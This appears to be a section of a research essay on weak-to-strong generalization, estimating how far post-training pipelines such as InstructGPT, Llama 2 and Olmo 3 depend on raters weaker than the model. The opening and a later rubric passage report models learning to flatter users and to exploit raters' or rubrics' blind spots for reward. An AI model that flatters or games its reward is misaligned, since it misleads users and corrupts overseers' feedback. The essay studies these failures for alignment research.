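In these cases, people's judgments fell short of what the model could do, and training on those judgments, or on an imitation of them, taught the model to exploit the gap. Using raters who are weaker than the model therefore doesn't guarantee weak-to-strong generalization. It doesn't rule it out either, since explained corrections were usually preferred to flattery and the model in the repaired reading experiment became more accurate.

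It is hard to say which outcome is more common. Researchers found these failures by checking against known answers, and OpenAI found its model's failure because the flattery became obvious. Nobody would have had a reason to investigate a model that had overcome its raters' mistakes, or one whose mistakes were persuasive enough to fool everyone who looked.

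## How much of a production pipeline depends on weaker raters

Raters' mistakes matter less to a finished model if most of its training signal comes from other sources. In the pipelines that developers have described in detail, human comparisons supplied nearly all of the feedback in 2022, but none of it for one open model at the end of 2025. The leading labs publish much less, and their models probably fall in between.

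### From InstructGPT to Olmo 3

The table shows who or what supplied the signal at each stage of three pipelines.

| Model | Examples to imitate | Comparisons | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Raters' answers to about 13,000 prompts | Raters' rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 31,000 prompts, scored by a reward model trained on the rankings |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 examples from hired annotators | 1.4 million by Meta's annotators, plus public data | Reward models trained on the comparisons |
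| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | About 2.25 million, nearly all written by other models | 200,000 pairs, ranked by the size of the model that wrote each response | About 105,000 prompts, 80% with automatic checks and 20% with an AI judge |

InstructGPT's raters mostly worked on prompts that ordinary people can judge. In the reward model's data, 72% of prompts asked for writing, brainstorming, chat or rewriting, and 15% were questions. Some choices that look like mistakes, such as preferring a helpful response to a more truthful one, may also have followed the instructions. When aims conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

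Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and chose between two responses. They were probably competent to judge the responses to many of these prompts, since people know what they meant by their own question and often know something about the subject. The reward models' accuracy was still rising with each new batch of labels when *Llama 2* came out, so the annotators' choices contained information the models had not yet learned. Only the largest chat model sampled and selected its own responses. The smaller ones learned from its selections, so human judgments reached them through another model.

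The Allen Institute for AI went further with Tülu 3, an open model from 2024. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) reports that strong models wrote responses to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored them, at a cost of about $10,000. The institute's next recipe, in *Olmo 3* (2025), has no stage in which raters compare responses. The version that reasons before answering was trained to imitate reasoning written by models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Reinforcement learning then used automatic checks for mathematics, code and precise instructions, while the open model Qwen3 32B judged general chat.

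People still made decisions that affected the whole model. The developers tried candidate versions in what they call "vibe tests" and used their impressions to help choose the final one. For the everyday chat version, they almost always preferred a model that gave shorter answers, and accepted lower benchmark scores to get it. These judges were researchers who knew the model well, and they made only a handful of choices, compared with many thousands by InstructGPT's raters.

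Olmo 3 shows that a pipeline can do without raters, but not that most do, because it is much weaker than the leading closed models and its developers had reason to prefer cheap data. Anthropic still had production-grade human labels for the Claude 4 generation in 2025. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes 150,000 manually labeled examples for a reward model. For each prompt, annotators ranked three responses, some of which came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1. Developers were therefore still collecting human judgments of answers from models that knew more than most annotators about many subjects.

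Outsiders cannot easily tell how common it is for production pipelines to depend on weaker raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, describes in detail how Meta turned human comparisons into training data for Llama 2, but found no such information in follow-up work.

### Which signals can be weaker than the model

A signal counts as weak supervision only where it is less accurate than the model's latent judgment. Every common signal can be less accurate in some cases, but those cases differ from signal to signal.

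| Signal | Usually reliable for | Can fall below the model on |
|---|---|---|
| General raters | Tone, clarity, following simple instructions | Specialist facts, long code, anything that takes too long to check |
| Domain experts | Work in their own field | Neighboring fields, rushed reviews, tasks where the model exceeds experts |
| User ratings | Whether the answer met the user's need | Facts the user did not know, flattering answers |
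| Verifiable rewards | Final answers, code with thorough tests | Cases with wrong reference answers or missing tests |
| AI judges with written rubrics | Long responses, criteria that need wide knowledge | Errors the judge shares with the policy or has learned from people |

Experts reduce the dependence on weaker raters by being right more often. In the earlier example, raters chose correctly in 55% of difficult comparisons and the model's latent judgment was right in 75%. An expert who was right in 90% would make the supervision on those prompts strong rather than weak. Experts are expensive, but a developer can record their answers and reuse them as references. One of Olmo 3's chat datasets consists of college-level exam questions with answers by specialists. The AI judge only has to decide whether a response matches the specialist's answer, which takes less knowledge than deciding whether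 the response is right.

Users who rate responses know what they wanted, but many do not read closely. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes finding the careful ones by showing each user pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should favor the stronger model, while casual users may choose at random, so the company keeps only the labels of users who clearly prefer the stronger model. This removes random errors but would not remove a taste for flattery, which contributed to the GPT-4o episode. It could also discard users who had good reasons to prefer the weaker model's answers.

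With verifiable rewards, no rater has to judge each response, but someone or something still has to supply the right answer or the tests. Olmo 3's developers had a model write both the solution and the tests for some coding problems. They kept each problem whose solution passed more than 80% of its tests, then deleted the tests the solution had failed. This removes many bad tests, but if the solution contains a mistake, it can also remove the tests that would have caught the mistake.

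A large share of a benchmark's reference answers can be wrong. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked MedCalc-Bench, a set of problems in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. To produce the reference answers, GPT-4 had extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and scripts had done the arithmetic. At least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin. A model trained on such answers is automatically rewarded for repeating the errors. Even where the checks are sound, gains on checkable tasks transfer poorly to open-ended ones.

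### Why an AI judge does not remove the human labels

An AI judge can apply more knowledge than a general rater and does not get tired. It also relies on human judgment, though less visibly, in up to three places: its training, its criteria and the test used to decide whether to trust it.

A judge trained on human comparisons learns the errors that raters share, just as any reward model does, so a policy trained on its scores still learns indirectly from those raters. Even a judge that developers only prompt, such as Qwen3 32B or GPT-4o, has usually had post-training that included human preferences.

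Written criteria leave more of the evaluation to the judge. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Gemini watches video of an agent acting in a virtual world and scores the agent from 0 to 100 under a rubric, which covers whether it completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. These scores replace further human demonstrations. People decided what counts as good behavior, but they don't need to be able to judge every video. A medical rubric could similarly award points for a correct dose and leave the judge to work out the right dose. The raters' knowledge then matters less, provided that the people who write the rubric know what to include, since a rubric that omits drug interactions will not reward an answer for mentioning them.

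Some developers now learn the criteria from human choices, which makes the pipeline depend on raters again. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model writes a rubric for each research question and earns reward when its rubric gives a higher score to the report that people preferred. The paper calls this reward the primary signal. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains rubrics for emotional support in much the same way. If people tend to prefer reports with many citations, a model can earn reward by writing rubrics that favor them. This is less of a problem for emotional support, since people are better able to judge what comforts them.

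Tests of AI judges usually treat agreement with people as accuracy. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a Gemini judge matched human labels on 68% of 155,577 comparisons, and the paper counts the rest as the judge's errors, though the person may have been wrong in some of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a more careful procedure. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model passes if its labels fit the group's at least as well as a typical member's, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. At least one model passed on nine of ten datasets.

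This is a reasonable way to replace annotators with something equivalent, but a poor way to find a better judge, because a model loses points for being right where most of the group is wrong. Calderon and colleagues also propose comparing the model with a single expert, which avoids the problem to the extent that the expert is right.

Replacing raters with a model does not by itself make supervision strong, because the judge can also be weaker than the policy. Olmo 3's developers used Qwen3 32B as a judge with its reasoning mode turned off. With reasoning off, it scored 54.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 21.3% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The 32-billion-parameter policy reached 58.1% and 72.5% by the end of training. The gap in mathematics may have mattered little, since the judge scored only chat, where its knowledge was roughly level with the policy's.

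### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

Geng and colleagues deliberately trained a model on responses worse than its own. Their idea, which they call delta learning, is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it would gain nothing by imitating either.

They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it minimizes

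$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability for a response and $\pi_0$ is the starting model's. The loss falls when training raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It does not require the policy to write anything like the chosen response.

In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that put an average of 5.9 bold headings in its answers. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. It had learned that more headings were better, so it used far more than either kind of example answer contained.

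The main experiment started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations. A small Qwen model wrote all the chosen responses, and an even smaller one wrote the rejected responses. No judge evaluated the responses. The table shows average scores on 11 tests.

| Preference data | Model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|
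| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data, scored by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The averages don't show that some teachers were stronger than their students on particular tests. On the MATH problems, even the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 41.6%, against 31.2% for the model it was teaching, and MATH accounts for about two fifths of the total gain in that row. But students also improved on tests where the teacher was weaker. On grade-school word problems, the student went from 76.0% to 79.8% after learning from a teacher that scored 66.2%.

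Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in a simple case, where every model is a linear classifier. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. If $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, the useful part of this movement is proportional to

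$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

Suppose the teachers are right 67% and 60% of the time and the student 80%, which correspond to cosines of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The useful part is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, which is positive, so the student can learn from two teachers that are both worse than itself. Errors that the teachers share to the same degree cancel in the subtraction. Their other errors act as noise, which in many dimensions is mostly unrelated to the student's mistakes, so the student improves if training stops early enough. With the same teachers, the useful part shrinks as the student improves, falling to about 0.02 for a student that is already right 90% of the time.

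Delta learning and RLHF with weak raters are weak supervision in different senses. In delta learning, the responses are weak but the comparisons are mostly right. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the best set of pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time. A rater who cannot judge a specialist answer supplies a wrong comparison, and delta learning does not correct comparisons that are wrong in the same way every time. The result is better evidence for the value of judging responses over writing them. Geng and colleagues suggest that preference labels on human-level outputs might one day help to train superhuman models. Raters would compare responses whose flaws they could see, and the model would have to extrapolate from the difference to better responses.

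That extension can fail. The model can learn any trait that differs between the two responses in a pair, as it did with bold headings. Larger models tend to write longer responses, so Olmo 3's developers kept only chat pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Even a real difference in quality does not always help. Tülu got worse after training on two sets of pairs in which the largest Qwen model's responses beat those of a slightly smaller one.

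*Olmo 3* used the method with a much stronger teacher. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, averaged 83.2% on a set of tests. The student, an early 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, averaged 70.3%. Training the student to imitate the chosen responses lowered its score to 64.5%, probably because it had already learned from better examples. Training it to prefer them over responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model raised its score to 72.9%. Because the teacher was stronger than the student, this is a way to get more out of a strong model, not to overcome weak supervision.

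The developers also tried a better judge and had better models write the responses. This gave worse results than their older data, apparently because nearly all the responses were good and the pairs no longer differed much. They fixed this by adding weak responses and using the worst one as the rejected response. RLHF has a related problem because raters increasingly choose between two good responses as models improve. Such responses are harder to tell apart, and the model learns less from the comparison even when the rater chooses correctly.

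### Labels from a very small model

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) weakened the judge instead. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on part of the crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF and had it label the rest. They then trained students 10 to 100 times larger on those labels and compared them with students trained on the crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs. By a separate reward model's scores, the small model's labels were about as good as the human ones or better. GPT-4 also rated the two kinds of student about equally.

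The results were close even though the small model agreed with the crowdworkers on only 60.6% of pairs. The two mostly disagreed about pairs in which neither response was much better. Where they agreed, the separate reward model scored the chosen response 2.27 points higher on average. Where they disagreed, it scored the crowdworkers' choice only 0.36 points higher on average, and it scored the small model's choice higher in 44% of these pairs. Across all pairs, the crowdworkers' choice scored an average of 1.52 points higher than the rejected response, and the small model's choice scored 1.23 points higher.

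Tao and Li also trained a student only on the pairs where the small model contradicted the crowdworkers. That student gained 1.79 points over the pretrained model, compared with 2.61 for a student trained on all the small model's labels. But each student had first learned to imitate the chosen responses, and the pretrained model had no training as an assistant. Much of the gain could have come from learning to answer like an assistant, which a student can learn from either response in a pair.

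The student in this experiment still depends on human labels, because the small model learned its preferences from crowdworkers. The separate reward model that scored the results may also have shared some of the crowdworkers' mistakes. But the study shows that sets of labels that often disagree can produce nearly the same policy, which the low PGR in OpenAI's reward-modeling test had not ruled out.

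### Estimating the share

A rough estimate of a pipeline's dependence on weak raters multiplies two numbers. If human comparisons made up 30% of the training signal and raters could not judge 20% of them, then

$$0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$$

and 6% of the signal would come from judgments the raters were not competent to make. Developers rarely publish either number, and the result would be hard to interpret even if they did.

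The share of InstructGPT's feedback that came from people depends on what one counts. People wrote or ranked responses for about 46,000 of the 77,000 prompts in its three stages, or 60%. The reward model scored responses to the other 31,000, but it had learned preferences only from the raters, so one could also say that all of the feedback came from human judgment. None of Olmo 3's feedback came directly from human comparisons, though the models that produced its data had probably learned from some.

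A small share of the data can also have a large effect. Reinforcement learning accounts for about 4% of the prompts in the pipeline of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, though the model attempts each of those prompts many times, so counting prompts understates how much training they provide. The reinforcement learning stage raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 34.4% to 47.6%, and a longer run raised it to 68.1%. By the end of the longer run, scores had also risen from 70.7% to 78.1% on the 2025 AIME and from 65.3% to 83.6% on safety tests, but only from 85.2% to 86.4% on general knowledge.

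Public data gives only indirect evidence about the second number. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* notes that about 5.5% of Chatbot Arena's preference data counts as "expert", meaning that the prompts are sophisticated and specific to a field. The share of pairs that voters judged badly could be lower than this, because people who ask expert questions may well be experts, or higher, because voters may also miss wrong answers to ordinary questions, such as those about medication.

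Bad labels also differ in how much damage they do. In Tao and Li's data, 39% of the labels changed, but the average lead of the chosen response fell by only a fifth. Some labels have a negative effect. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted preference data by how easily a reward model learned it, then trained one reward model on all of it and another on only the easily learned pairs. The policy trained with the second reward model did better, even though that reward model had seen half as much data. Pairs that are hard to learn include wrong labels, but they may also include correct labels on difficult questions, which a developer would want to keep.

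An overall percentage also doesn't show where the weak judgments fall. Raters can judge tone, and unit tests can outweigh their mistakes about short programs, but specialist advice has neither advantage. If specialist advice made up 8% of the training signal and contained all of the 6% that raters could not judge, three quarters of its signal would be weak. The model's medical or legal advice might then depend heavily on weak-to-strong training, even though the model as a whole hardly would. An estimate for each ability would therefore be more useful than one for the whole pipeline.

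### Relabeling the data

A developer could directly measure how much a pipeline depends on weaker raters by correcting their labels and seeing what changes. The developer would give a sample of production comparisons to experts to relabel, with enough time, references and the ability to run code. The developer would then train one reward model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, and use each to train a policy from the same starting point. Other experts would compare the two policies' answers to new prompts without knowing which policy produced which answer.

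If the policy trained on corrected labels were clearly better, that would mean the raters' mistakes had been holding the model back. A tie could mean that the raters made few mistakes, that the model generalized past them, or that the comparisons had little effect. The number of labels the experts changed would help show whether the raters made few mistakes. To test whether the comparisons had an effect, the developer could train a third policy without them. If it were worse than the other two, the comparisons had mattered, and if the experts had also changed many labels, the model must have overcome the raters' mistakes. A fourth policy, trained on the corrected labels with as many flipped at random as the experts had changed, would show how much of this was only random errors averaging out.

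No developer appears to have published the full test, but several experiments approximate parts of it. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) relabeled HH-RLHF using an automated method that applies safety rules. In most cases, reward models trained on the new labels did better on a safety benchmark than those trained on the original human labels. The experiment tested only reward models, so it does not show whether a policy would have behaved differently. Anthropic's comparison of production labels with labels from internal coherence maximization did include policies, but it replaced the raters with a method that may have been no better informed.

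Ye and colleagues compared trained policies using labels that were clearly better than the original ones. For MedCalc-Bench, they had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a tool for running code, recalculate each answer without seeing the original. They generally kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed. Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 test cases, chosen from those where the old and new labels differed most. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 74% of these cases, and the old labels matched in 20%.

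Two identical copies of Qwen3-8B were trained with reinforcement learning on 4,593 problems, one with the old answers and one with the new. Both started at 28% on the physicians' cases. The copy trained on the old answers reached 38.4%, and the other reached 51.9%. On a wider set of 887 test problems, they scored 62.6% and 71.4% respectively, but the new labels served as the answer key there, which favors the model that learned from the same source. On related medical tests, the difference was about one point.

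On the contested cases, training on the old labels therefore produced about 44% of the improvement that training on the new ones did (10.4 points out of 23.9), even though the old labels were wrong on most cases of this kind. That could be weak-to-strong generalization, but there are simpler explanations. Most of the old labels on other problems were right and could have taught the model how to calculate the scores. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning the required answer format. The two copies' scores differ by about seven of the 50 cases.

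The experiment shows that better labels can matter a good deal even when the model already has relevant knowledge. It is weaker evidence about raters, because GPT-4 produced the old labels with the help of scripts, and the training compared each answer with a number instead of using a reward model. A model that confuses two lab values also makes a different kind of mistake from a rater who prefers the more confident of two answers.

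Researchers could use public data to test whether reward models learn different things from expert and non-expert human raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Researchers could train one reward model on the experts' choices and another on the crowdworkers', then train a policy with each to see whether any difference survives reinforcement learning. The dataset also records separate judgments of helpfulness and truthfulness, so they could look first at the pairs where experts and crowdworkers disagreed about which response was more truthful.
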